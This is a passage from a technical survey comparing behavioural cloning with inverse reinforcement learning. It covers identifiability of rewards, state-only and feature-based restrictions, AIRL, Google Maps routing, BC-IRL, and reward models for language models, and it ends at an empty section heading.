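where ‖R‖ is the largest absolute reward, and the recorded states follow the demonstrator's long-run distribution. This is the quadratic bound again, with 1/(1 − γ) as the length of the task. For γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.001, it allows a loss of 20 out of a possible value of 100.

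Piot and colleagues compare the clone's bound with the one for SCIRL, a reward-inference method they had helped to develop. SCIRL's bound has an extra term for errors in estimating the features that the demonstrator accumulates, and it can have a larger constant. They conclude that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors. But the two bounds measure different things. The clone's bound covers its loss under any reward, including the true one, while SCIRL's covers how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour under the inferred reward. A constant reward would make that shortfall zero, even though it would be useless.

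Their experiments gave more varied results. They generated 100 random decision problems, each with 50 to 100 states, five to ten actions per state and two to five possible next states per action. The discount factor was 0.99. For each problem they computed an optimal demonstrator and recorded a single run of 50 to 500 steps, and repeated this 100 times for each length.

The comparison included three learners:

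- A classifier that copied the recorded actions.
- SCIRL, which trains a classifier on the features that the demonstrator goes on to accumulate after each action, and uses the resulting weights as a reward.
- Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that matches the demonstrator's features while staying as close as possible to a random policy. It also received 50 random runs of ten steps each.

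Piot and colleagues measured the share of the demonstrator's value that each learner lost, averaged equally over all starting states. This tests the learners on unvisited states, since a run of 50 steps can't cover all the states in most of these problems. They then repeated the comparison on 50 altered versions of each problem, in which every action could lead to the same states as before but with different probabilities.

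| True reward | Original dynamics | Altered dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random number for every state and action | Copying wins as the data grow | Copying wins |
| Zero for at least 98% of state-action pairs | Reward inference wins | Reward inference wins, and with enough data beats the demonstrator's original policy |
| Random number for each state, whatever the action | Reward inference wins by more | The same, with less data |

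A perfect clone would keep following the demonstrator's original policy after the dynamics changed, so that policy's performance is the natural limit for copying. For the last two kinds of reward, planning with an inferred reward performed better than that policy.

Piot and colleagues explain the pattern by how far ahead the demonstrator has to look. When every action has its own reward, the immediate reward largely determines the choice, and a mistake does little harm because similar rewards are available at the next step. When rewards are sparse or depend only on the state, a good action is one that leads to a good state. They say they have no proof of why reward inference does better in these cases.

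The two-state example suggests a reason. If every action has its own independent reward, the best action in an unvisited state depends mainly on that state's rewards, and the demonstrations contain almost no evidence about them. If the reward depends only on the state, the best action depends on where each action leads. The planner already has that information, and the demonstrations give some evidence about which destinations are good.

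The comparison favoured reward inference in two ways. Both reward learners planned with the exact dynamics, which the classifier never received. The problems also didn't define which states were similar, so the classifier could only act arbitrarily in a state without data, whereas a neural network might have reused an action from a similar state. Piot and colleagues didn't run the same planner with a reward for copying the recorded actions, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the dynamics. In the first row, the reward learners also had the dynamics and still lost, so the dynamics alone aren't enough to win.

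### Giving the dynamics to a classifier

Geist (2016) argued in *Contrôle optimal et apprentissage automatique, applications aux interactions homme-machine* that imitation should take account of the dynamics even when it doesn't estimate a reward, because in control problems the effect of a decision matters more than the decision itself. Piot, Geist and Pietquin had already built a classifier on this principle, called RCAL, which they described in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (2014).

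An ordinary classifier gives each action a score q(s,a) and takes the action with the highest score. If we read the scores as long-run values, they imply a reward,

q(s,a) − γE_P[max q(s',a')],

where the maximum is over the actions a' available in the next state. RCAL fits the demonstrated actions but adds a penalty on the size of these implied rewards, which it estimates from recorded transitions. The penalty expresses a belief that most rewards are zero.

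In the two-state world, the penalty makes the scores in o depend on those in p. If staying in p scores 1 and the implied rewards in o are zero, moving out of o scores 0.9 and staying in o scores 0.81. The classifier therefore returns to the path without first inferring a reward and planning with it.

Piot and colleagues tested RCAL in a simulated car on a three-lane highway, with five demonstrations per trial. When the learners had only the demonstrations, the reward learners did badly, because the planning algorithm that turned their rewards into policies had too few transitions to converge. RCAL beat the same classifier without the penalty. The researchers then added 100 ten-step runs by a random driver, which show what the actions do but contain no information about what the demonstrator wants. With these runs, SCIRL performed about as well as RCAL, and both did much better than the plain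 classifier.

This is good evidence that the dynamics account for much of the gain, though RCAL's preference for sparse rewards also suited the highway task, where most situations gave no reward. In a second set of random problems, where a tenth of the states had a reward, RCAL did slightly better than the plain classifier with demonstrations alone and much better once the random runs were added.

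The 2017 sequel, *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that when the dynamics are known, the formula above gives a one-to-one correspondence between tables of scores and rewards. Piot, Geist and Pietquin use this correspondence to treat imitation and reward inference as two descriptions of the same solutions, and report that algorithms derived from the correspondence outperform standard versions of both. But many tables of scores recommend the demonstrated actions, and these tables can rank actions differently in states the demonstrator never visited.

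### Limited data and limited learners

Planning far ahead can also hurt when demonstrations are scarce. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss by two terms. One comes from estimating the reward with limited data, and in their analysis it grows as the learner plans further ahead. The other comes from planning less far ahead than the demonstrator, and it shrinks to zero as the learner's discount factor approaches the demonstrator's. With little data, a learner may therefore do better with a lower discount factor than the true one. Experiments on four tasks supported this, with the learner choosing its discount factor by testing on held-out demonstrations.

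Steering back to familiar states also assumes the learner can reach them and behave as the demonstrator does. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that can't. A simulated humanoid may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but not reach that point. A robot arm may bring a peg close to a hole but lack the sense of touch a person uses to insert it.

These methods save computation by starting the learner's practice from states in the demonstrations, rather than making it explore the whole environment. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* proves that they still avoid compounding errors if the learner's set of policies meets a condition that doesn't depend on the reward. But it also shows that practising from a broader set of states helps when the learner can't do what the demonstrator does.

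A learner that can't follow the demonstrator has to choose among methods the demonstrator didn't use. The robot might tilt the peg and work it in slowly, or push harder and risk scratching the part. It can learn from practice that both methods get the peg into the hole. To choose between them, it needs to know how much a scratch matters compared with a delay, and a person who inserts every peg quickly and cleanly never has to make that trade-off.

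## Restricting what the reward may depend on

A learner with demonstrations from only one environment can narrow down the reward by assuming something about its form. The most common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Another is that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features chosen by an engineer.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Under soft optimality, every feasible reward has the form λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE_P[V(s')], and V can be any function. If the reward depends only on the state, this expression has to give the same number for every action in a state. For any two actions a and b in the same state, that means

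λ log π(a|s) − λ log π(b|s) = γ(E_a[V(s')] − E_b[V(s')]),

where E_a and E_b are averages over the states that each action can lead to. Any preference between two actions must therefore come from where they lead. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits the demonstrations if and only if some V solves all of these equations.

At the junction, the equation for turning left and right is 1.39 = 0.9Δ, where Δ = V(x) − V(y), so Δ is 1.54. If the two roads swap destinations, the demonstrator is predicted to turn left 20% of the time. Every row of the table fitted the demonstrations, but only one is consistent with the assumption. The assumption also rules out the log π reward, which has V = 0 everywhere, unless the demonstrator takes all actions equally often.

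Demonstrations can contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. With 100 states and five actions, there are 400 equations but only 99 unknowns, because adding a constant to V changes nothing, so the equations may have no solution. No state-only reward fits the junction task as a whole, because actions m and n at x both end the trip, yet the demonstrator takes m nine times as often. For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the V that comes closest to solving the equations, which keeps the reward's dependence on the action small.

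### When a state-only reward is still ambiguous

Even if a state-only reward fits the behaviour, others may fit too. Cao and colleagues show that the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if, for every non-constant function of the state, there is some state where the choice of action changes the function's average over the next states. Kang gives an equivalent condition.

A chequered board is a simple environment where this fails. Suppose a demonstrator has to move one square up, down, left or right at every step, so that it always goes from a white square to a black one or back. Add c to the reward on white squares and subtract c/γ on black squares. Starting from a white square, the changes add up to

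c − γ(c/γ) + γ²c − γ³(c/γ) + … = 0,

whichever route the demonstrator takes. From a black square they add up to −c/γ, again for every route. So the demonstrations can't show whether white squares are better than black ones. This matters if the new environment allows standing still, because the learner then has to decide where to stop.

Cao and colleagues give a check for environments where each action has a single outcome. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and the check is whether chains of links connect all the states. On the board, links only join squares of the same colour. If the demonstrator could also stand still, each square would be linked to its neighbours, and the demonstrations would determine the reward up to a constant.

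Chance outcomes make the condition harder to meet. The commuter's two possible rewards, one for disliking jams and one for disliking fast traffic, are both state-only, but they still lead to different predictions about the roadworks. She has two actions at home but three possible next states: a clear bridge, a jammed bridge and the ring road. Her choices therefore show only how the bridge compares on average with the ring road. If she could also leave early, when the chance of a jam is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the frequency of early trips would provide a second equation, which would distinguish the two rewards. The check with links is enough in random environments if every state has at least as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

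Another restriction lets the reward depend on the action but not on how much time is left before a known deadline. A demonstrator at the junction with only one step left gains nothing from reaching x. If it still turns left 80% of the time, it likes the turn itself, and if it turns left only half the time, it normally turns left to reach x. Cao and colleagues extend work by Kim and colleagues on this idea and prove that behaviour at different distances from the deadline can determine the whole reward up to a constant. This requires the demonstrator's possible routes to be varied enough, which they aren't on the chequered board, because the colour of the square at each step is fixed in advance.

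### Weighted sums of known features

With features, the learner assumes that r(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_dφ_d(s,a), where the features φ are known and it has to find the d weights w. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the feasible rewards geometrically, as the intersection of the permitted class with the set of rewards that differ from the true one by potential shaping. Two different sets of weights can therefore fit the same demonstrations only if the difference between their rewards is potential shaping. With three features and hundreds of states, this is usually impossible, because some weighted sum of the features would have to be a shaping term.

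Suppose the commuter's reward depends only on minutes lost, at −w per minute. The bridge's advantage over the ring road is then 8.1w. The advantage in the records is 8.1, so w is 1 and the predicted share of bridge trips during roadworks is 37%. A state-only reward did not determine this share.

Now add one more feature, a dislike u of driving over a clear bridge in fast traffic. The records then require

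8.1w − 0.72u = 8.1,

which has many solutions.

| Cost per minute, w | Dislike of a clear bridge, u | Bridge trips before roadworks | Bridge trips during roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11.25 | 83% | 69% |
| 1 | 0 | 83% | 37% |
| 2 | 11.25 | 83% | 13% |

Leaving out the second feature means assuming that u is zero, which the records can't confirm. Using a familiar formula for the reward doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. Cao and colleagues show that the ambiguity can persist in a standard control problem where the reward and the value function are both quadratic.

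### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The best-known demonstration that a restricted reward can transfer is by Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, usually called AIRL, works on large tasks with unknown dynamics. Like GAIL, it trains the learner against a scoring function, but here the function has a particular form:

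D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where D is the estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator, π is the learner's current policy and f is a function to be learned. Once the learner behaves exactly like the demonstrator, D is one half everywhere. But because π is part of the formula, f still has to equal log π(a|s).

If f can be any function of state and action, AIRL therefore learns the log π reward, which reproduces cloning when the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues recognised the problem and split f into a reward g and a shaping function h:

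f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

If a soft-optimal demonstrator has λ = 1 and a state-only reward r, and each action has a single outcome, then log π(a|s) equals r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). The learner's expression, g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), matches this when g is the true reward and h is V. If all the states are connected by links, this is the only solution, apart from constants. After training, the learner discards h and keeps g.

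In small random tasks with 16 states and four actions, this method recovered the true reward up to a constant. This was possible because there are 48 state-only equations for 15 unknowns. When Fu and colleagues changed the dynamics, a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal, while one trained on a reward that could depend on the action did only slightly better than acting at random.

They then tested two larger tasks. In the first, a point had to go left around a wall to reach a goal in a small maze, but in the test maze it had to go right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. When the reward could depend on the action, it encouraged the learner to take the old route, which was now blocked. A policy learned by GAIL in the original maze also failed, with an average score of −29.9.

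The second task used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. For the test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl using its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs. The transferred GAIL policy scored −58.8, and the ant also failed to move forwards with a reward that could depend on the action. An ant trained directly on the true reward scored 315.5, so the ant trained on the inferred state-only reward reached about 41% of that score.

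On its own, the comparison with GAIL is weak evidence for inferring rewards, because the GAIL policy had no chance to practise with the damaged body. The comparison with the action-dependent reward is more informative, because that learner also trained a new policy in the changed environment and still failed. Practice was therefore not enough, and restricting what the reward could depend on made a large difference.

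Fu and colleagues also chose tasks that suited the restriction. Reaching a place and running forwards are goals about the state, and their reward g was a linear function of the state variables. On Half-Cheetah, a running benchmark where the environment did not change, the state-only version scored 891.9, compared with 1,839.8 for the unrestricted version and 1,642.8 for GAIL, possibly because running benchmarks often penalise effort, which depends on the action.

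### What later work found

Cao and colleagues noticed that Fu and colleagues' condition on the dynamics doesn't make clear what role actions play. The condition links two states if both can be reached from a third state "with positive probability", which includes two chance outcomes of the same action. On that reading, a world with only one action can satisfy the condition, even though watching someone with no choices reveals nothing about the reward. Gleave and Toyer prove the result for the case where each action has only one possible outcome, so this problem doesn't arise.

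*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives another counterexample, in which a middle state leads at random to itself or to either of two dead ends. The paper proposes a replacement condition, which requires that the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, minus the identity matrix, has rank one less than the number of states. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a rank condition holds in large state spaces.

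However, Zhang and colleagues' condition isn't sufficient to identify the reward. It averages over the demonstrator's actions, which removes the differences between actions that make identification possible. The chequered board satisfies it at any size, since the demonstrator can get from any square to any other, but the relative worth of white and black squares remains unknown. The board correctly fails Cao and colleagues' condition, which compares the actions in each state.

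In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) later ran AIRL on the disabled ant but couldn't match the published performance. Their own method inferred a reward from 16 runs of the healthy ant. With that reward, the disabled ant learned to crawl forwards, using the broken legs as supports. This success is independent evidence that a reward can transfer in this task, but the failed replication suggests that AIRL is hard to reproduce.

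Zhang and colleagues blame some of the poor results on the algorithm that trains the learner's policy. They ran five transfer tests, three with altered mazes, one with the disabled ant and one with an ant whose legs were twice as long. Transfer was poor when they trained the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), which includes a bonus for randomising, while inferring the reward. Transfer was much better when they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) at that stage and then SAC to train the new policy. This combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward and better than a cloned policy carried over from the original environment.

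Their explanation is that the demonstrator in their theory maximises reward alone, while SAC maximises reward plus the bonus. The inferred reward then contains an extra term to account for the bonus. This term depends on the demonstrator's policy, and therefore on the old dynamics, so it can mislead a learner in a new environment. A state-only reward doesn't prevent this if the model of the demonstrator's behaviour is wrong.

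### Routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest published application, a route model. Its states are about 200 million road segments, and its actions are turns from one segment to the next. Training used 110 million demonstrated routes and validation used another 10 million, all from a two-week period. The largest reward model has 360 million parameters, and the final global model took 1.4 GPU-years to train.

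Barnes and colleagues measured how often the recommended route exactly matched the traveller's route. Their baseline picks the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, their method raised the match rate from about 43% to 50%, a relative increase they give as 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, measured in a smaller set of cities, the increase over the baseline was 24.1%. The other comparisons were with the plain fastest route and with earlier reward-inference methods. Their method beat those earlier methods by less than half a percentage point.

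The baselines did not include a cloned policy, so the experiment can't show that inferring a reward beats copying. Barnes and colleagues chose rewards largely for practical reasons. A policy has to know the destination, since the correct turn for the airport may be wrong for the station. A policy stored as a lookup table would therefore need a separate set of entries for each possible destination. The same road-segment rewards can be used for every destination. Google can calculate them once, store them, and find each route with a fast search algorithm, whereas a learned policy would have to run at every step of every requested route.

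This is a real advantage on trips to new destinations, and it doesn't require knowing the true reward. The model has no discounting, and each turn leads to one known segment, so potential shaping adds the same amount to every route between the same two places. The shaping therefore doesn't change the best route to a new destination or the best way round a closed road.

The results also show what a restriction on features can cost. In nine test cities, Barnes and colleagues compared several reward models for driving:

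| Reward | Routes matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 45.5% |
| Neural network on road features | 46.3% |
| Neural network plus a separate number for each segment | 50.3% |

More than half of the improvement over the hand-tuned penalties came from adding the separate numbers. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a segment as private because of a gate that never closes, and the model learned to cancel the penalty for that segment. That correction doesn't help with gates elsewhere, so this part of the reward resembles a memory of particular roads. The road features don't transfer perfectly either, as models trained in one region did worse in others. Gammelli and colleagues' robot would face the same problem, since it was built on the assumption that speed limits and stop signs matter equally everywhere.

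### When the restriction is wrong

Suppose a cyclist at the junction likes x and y equally but turns left 80% of the time because turning right means riding up a steep ramp. A learner that assumes a state-only reward will attribute her choice to the destinations and infer that x is better than y by 1.54.

More data narrows the learner's confidence interval around the wrong value. After 10,000 recorded turns, the 95% interval for Δ would run from about 1.49 to 1.59, although the true value is 0. If the roads then swap destinations but the ramp stays on the right, she still turns left 80% of the time. The clone predicts this correctly, but the planner predicts 20%.

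The ditch that was hard to climb out of caused the same kind of error in a state the demonstrator never visited. In both cases the demonstrations fit the wrong reward perfectly, and the restriction on what the reward may depend on determines the prediction. Choosing the simplest reward wouldn't obviously help, since a reward that penalises a ramp is no more complicated than one that favours x.

Fu and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is state-only, any reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must also be state-only. For rewards that may depend on the action, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that the learner must recover the demonstrator's reward up to a constant. No state-only reward can meet that requirement for the cyclist, whose reward depends on the action.

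A defender of the restriction could reply that richer demonstrations would expose the error. If there were also a flat lane to y, a state-only reward would predict that the cyclist takes the lane and the ramp equally often, since both lead to y, but she would actually take the lane four times as often. It is therefore worth checking how well a restricted reward fits, and AIRL's low score on Half-Cheetah may be a sign of poor fit. But the check only works if the demonstrator has choices that separate effort from destination.

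The restriction can also become too weak if the engineer puts too much into the state. If the state includes the previous state and action, a "state-only" reward can penalise effort one step late. It can then represent any reward that depends on the action, so the original ambiguity returns.

### Copying the intended next state

A policy can rely on the same assumption as a state-only reward. The learner can copy the state the demonstrator moves to next, rather than the action, and then find an action that leads to that state in the new environment.

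Such methods already exist for a different purpose, learning from a record of states without the actions, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call implicit imitation. Some use an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action that leads from one state to another. At the junction, a learner could copy the demonstrator by taking the road to x 80% of the time. After the roads swap destinations, it would try both turns to update its inverse dynamics model, and then turn left 20% of the time.

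The planner with a state-only reward does exactly this. If each action has a single outcome and the reward depends only on the state, a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses between actions according to where they lead. Swapping the actions' labels leaves V unchanged, so the demonstrator moves to each next state as often as before. Copying next states therefore works as well as planning here, without needing a reward or a discount factor. It also makes the same mistake with the cyclist. Copying "go to x" instead of "turn left" requires an assumption about what she cares about, which either a policy or a reward can express.

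The equivalence no longer holds when the new environment doesn't offer the same next states. In Fu and colleagues' maze, the demonstrator's next position may be behind a wall, and the disabled ant can't reproduce a healthy ant's movements. Roadworks change the odds of a jam, so the commuter can't keep her old mixture of clear and jammed bridges. Copying next states also ignores what can happen after them. If action m disappears at x, the learner still heads for x 80% of the time, although every feasible reward implies a rate of 33%.

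A more flexible learner could practise in the new maze until the places it visits match the demonstrator's as closely as the walls allow. This would probably take it to the goal, because the demonstrator's runs end there. Fu and colleagues carried over GAIL's finished policy instead of training GAIL again in the new maze, so they didn't test this. Matching would be less useful if the goal were behind a wall. The learner would then have to choose among the places it could still reach, and how often the demonstrator passed through each on the way to the goal is a poor guide to which one the demonstrator would choose instead.

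## Whether a reward is easier to learn than a policy

When many functions fit the same data, neural networks tend to learn simple ones. This is an argument for reward inference even when the data don't identify the reward. If the demonstrator's reward is simpler than the demonstrator's policy, a learner may find roughly the right reward from demonstrations that aren't enough to learn the policy by copying. The word "succinct" in Ng and Russell's claim refers to this advantage.

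### A maze and a red light

Suppose a maze has 400 squares and no loops, so exactly one route leads from any square to the exit. A demonstrator always walks to the exit. We can describe the reward by saying which square is the exit, but describing the policy as a list takes a direction for every square.

The counting bound for cloning depends on the number of candidate policies. A clone that may choose any of four directions in each square has 4⁴⁰⁰ candidates. A learner that knows the map and considers only rewards for reaching a single square has 400, because each possible exit gives one policy. To guarantee a loss of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the reward learner needs about 900 recorded episodes and the clone needs about 56,000. These are worst-case figures, and one completed run would often be enough for the reward learner, since the run ends at the exit.

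However, the policy is only long if the learner stores it as a list of turns. A learner that has the map and can find routes could store it as "take the route to the exit", which is as short as the reward. A clone that chose among the same 400 policies would have the same guarantee as the reward learner. So the argument applies to clones that have to learn each turn separately, as ordinary networks without a built-in planner largely do.

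It also needs the learner to prefer simple rewards. The log π reward fits the demonstrations too, but it is as complicated as the policy, since taking an exponential turns one into the other without any planning. A learner that settled on it would have to learn a direction for every square, like the clone. Under soft optimality, every feasible reward has the form λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE_P[V(s')] for some function V. In the maze, log π and V are both complicated, but with the right V most of the complications cancel and leave a simple reward. The preference for simplicity therefore selects a V, which the demonstrations can't do.

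In other tasks, the policy is simpler than the demonstrator's true reward. A driver who stops at every red light follows a one-line rule. Her reasons may include the risk of a crash, the fine, the seconds she loses and what her passengers think, and her stopping every time doesn't show how much each matters. The simplest reward that explains her behaviour restates the rule by giving 1 for stopping at a red light and 0 for driving on. If an ambulance comes up behind and needs room, a planner with this reward and a clone of the driver both stay where they are.

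log π is always a feasible reward, so the simplest feasible reward is never much more complicated than the policy. But it can be much simpler than the true reward, and then a preference for simplicity leads back to copying. Simplicity can also fail to separate two rewards. If the exit is in the top right-hand corner of the maze, "reach the exit" and "reach the top right-hand corner" are about equally short and fit every demonstration, but they reward different behaviour once the builder moves the exit.

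This fits the results of Piot, Geist and Pietquin on random decision problems. Copying behaviour did better than inferring a reward only when each pair of state and action had its own reward, which made the reward longer to describe than the policy.

### Rewards that trace the demonstrations

A reward learner may not find the true reward even when that reward is simple. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a point that moves across a flat surface towards a goal in the centre. The learner saw four demonstrations, one from each corner. The reward "get closer to the centre" would explain all of them.

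Several maximum-entropy methods, including AIRL, instead learned a reward shaped like an X, high along the four demonstrated paths and low everywhere else. These methods raise the reward where the demonstrator goes and lower it where the learner goes. An X-shaped reward meets that objective well, but it gives almost no guidance to an agent that starts between the arms. Szot and colleagues call this overfitting to the demonstrations.

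Their own method, BC-IRL, judges a reward by the behaviour it produces. Each round has two steps:

- The agent practises in the environment and updates its policy to earn more of the current reward.
- The method measures the squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the demonstrator's actions in the demonstrated states. It then works out how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy update, and adjusts the reward to make that difference smaller.

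The second step uses the same error measure as cloning, but it changes the reward instead of the policy. The agent explores as it practises, so the reward has to guide it back towards the demonstrator's behaviour from places the demonstrator never visited. In the point task, the learned reward rose smoothly to a peak at the goal.

Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from starting positions that didn't overlap with the original ones. With the BC-IRL reward, the point finished an average of 0.04 from the goal. The average was 0.53 with AIRL, 1.04 with f-IRL, and 0.36 with a maximum-entropy method that calculated exactly on a grid. The averages for AIRL and the exact method varied a lot between the three runs.

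With three times as much training, however, the policy trained on AIRL's reward got to within 0.08 of the goal. The peak of that reward was already close to the goal, but the agent needed longer to find it. Much of BC-IRL's advantage here therefore came from a reward that was easier to learn from, rather than one whose peak was closer to the goal. The theory of feasible rewards doesn't capture this difference, because it covers only which policy is best under a reward, not how hard that policy is to find.

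The result was also less clear when an obstacle blocked the way to the goal. BC-IRL's average distance rose to 0.79, with large variation between runs, compared with 0.83 for the exact maximum-entropy method. Policies trained on a hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal did better than those trained on the BC-IRL reward.

### Reaching for new goals

The main experiment used a simulated Fetch robot, whose arm has seven joints. The robot had 20 steps to bring the end of its arm within 10 centimetres of a goal that changed each episode. The learners saw 100 demonstrations with goals inside a cube with 20-centimetre sides. Szot and colleagues then tested them with goals in larger cubes. This task resembles the maze because the reward is simply the distance to the goal, while the policy has to coordinate seven joints.

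| Method | What it carries over | Success, 25 cm cube | Success, 40 cm cube | Success, 55 cm cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | Reward | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL | Reward | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL | Policy | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL | Policy | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| GAIL | Policy | 88% | 58% | 37% |
| Behavioural cloning | Policy | 86% | 56% | 35% |

In the largest cube, BC-IRL's reward led to more than twice the clone's success rate. The results were similar when the tests excluded the region covered by the demonstrations, with success rates of 78% for BC-IRL's reward, 34% for AIRL's and 39% for the clone.

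The comparison with cloning favours the learned rewards, because each reward was used to train a new policy on the test goals, while the clone got no further training. The policy BC-IRL learned on the original goals is a fairer match for the clone. It succeeded 48% of the time in the largest cube, 13 percentage points more than the clone. Training on the test goals with the learned reward added the other 28 points of BC-IRL's lead.

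Practice alone wasn't enough, since an agent that practised with AIRL's reward in the largest cube did no better than the clone. Both reward-learning methods used state-only rewards and saw the same demonstrations, and both succeeded at least 96% of the time on the original goals. Success on those goals is therefore weak evidence of how far a reward will generalise, and restricting the reward to the state didn't by itself ensure that it generalised.

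BC-IRL also needed few demonstrations. With five instead of 100, it succeeded on all the goals in the 40-centimetre cube and 69% of those in the 55-centimetre cube. In another test, three robot fingers had to reach target positions given a single demonstration. From new starting positions, the fingers ended up about half as far from the targets with BC-IRL's reward as with AIRL's.

The goal in all of these tasks is to reach a place. The results show that a method can find a simple reward where one exists, and that the choice of training objective matters a lot, but they don't show how often the tasks people care about have simple rewards.

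### When reward and policy contain the same information

Language models let researchers study simplicity separately from ambiguity. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The dynamics are known and fixed, because each token is added to the end of the text. Potential shaping therefore adds the same amount to every complete response to a given prompt, so it never affects which response is best.

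Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, used this setting to ask why learning a reward first helps. Their data are preferences rather than demonstrations. For each prompt, someone has marked one of two responses as better. A developer can train the language model directly on these comparisons, for instance with direct preference optimisation (DPO), or can first train a reward model to predict the preferences and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The second approach often works better, even though the reward model contains no information beyond what was in the comparisons.

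Swamy and colleagues first prove that the two routes produce the same model under ideal conditions. Suppose the reward of a response must be the total log-probability that some language model π gives it. As with cloning, planning with log π only gives back π, so learning the reward first produces the same model as direct training.

In their experiments, the reward step still helped. The task was to write short summaries, and GPT-4o judged the results. Both routes used the same preferences, starting model and training algorithm. On the reward route, the language model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a new training pair. The reward route's win rate was roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher than that of direct training, over a range of dataset sizes.

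Several other explanations fitted the results poorly. Nearly tripling the number of practice prompts barely changed the win rate, so the benefit didn't seem to come from more practice data. The reward step also helped when all the preferences came from a narrow set of summaries, so its benefit didn't depend on training the reward model on more varied data.

Swamy and colleagues propose that it is easier to recognise a good summary than to write one. The reward model can then be a relatively simple function, which takes less data to learn. Training on it limits the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, as in the maze with 400 possible exits. They prove that direct training restricted to the same policies would give the same result if the learner can represent the solutions. But they know of no practical way to impose that restriction without learning a reward first.

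Log-probabilities don't give this benefit. A token's log-probability reflects how good the best continuations after it are, so it behaves like the long-run value Q rather than a reward. Converting Q into a policy takes one line of algebra, but computing Q from a simple reward requires planning. A learner that fits log-probabilities therefore has to learn the result of that planning from the data.

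If this explanation is right, the reward step should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. With summaries of only two words, the reward step raised the win rate by about one point. When summaries were scored by the number of words they shared, in order, with a human-written reference, the reward step gave no improvement, although further direct training still raised the score slightly.

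Both results fit the explanation, but each test changed more than the difficulty of judging. The two-word task also replaced human preferences with GPT-4o's. In the other task, the reward model had no access to the reference summary for a new prompt, so it may have had little to learn that would generalise. Swamy and colleagues claim only that this is the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The hypothesis predicts that the benefit will disappear with unlimited data, but they couldn't observe this.

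### Separate reward models and log-probabilities

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes part of this explanation. It compares two ways of scoring a response, using the same language model and the same preference data. An explicit reward model adds a layer that turns the network's internal representation of the whole response into a score. An implicit one uses β log(π/π_ref) as the score, where π and π_ref are the probabilities the model gives the response after and before training, and β is a constant. Earlier studies had found that implicit reward models were worse at ranking new responses.

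Razin and colleagues rule out one possible reason by proving that an implicit reward doesn't have to learn to write good responses in order to recognise them. The score depends on how much a response's probability has risen, not on how high it is. To score correct responses above wrong ones by a margin of β, the model needs to raise their probability by a factor of at most 2.7, so a model that started with almost no chance of writing a correct response can still have almost none.

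One experiment tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it never produced a correct route.

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to wording instead. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of other words that would fit in the same place, often including its synonyms. In one experiment, they trained both kinds of model to prefer responses that agreed with a statement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit model still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit model preferred the agreeing one only about 2% of the time.

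The next table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly in larger tests, averaged over six language models. The changes in wording include translations of the responses.

| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar data | 75% | 65% |
| General chat | Changed wording | 67% | 60% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
| Mathematics | Similar data | 97% | 97% |
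| Mathematics | Changed wording | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

The explicit models handled changes in wording better, but not changes in subject. After training on chat, the implicit models scored ten points higher on mathematics and code. A separate reward therefore doesn't generalise better to every kind of new situation. Where it does, the reason may be how the network represents responses rather than how simple the reward is.

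The two studies do not conflict over why language models trained through a reward step write better responses. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between judging and writing may explain this. They reject it only as the reason explicit rewards rank responses more accurately.

### From preferences to demonstrations

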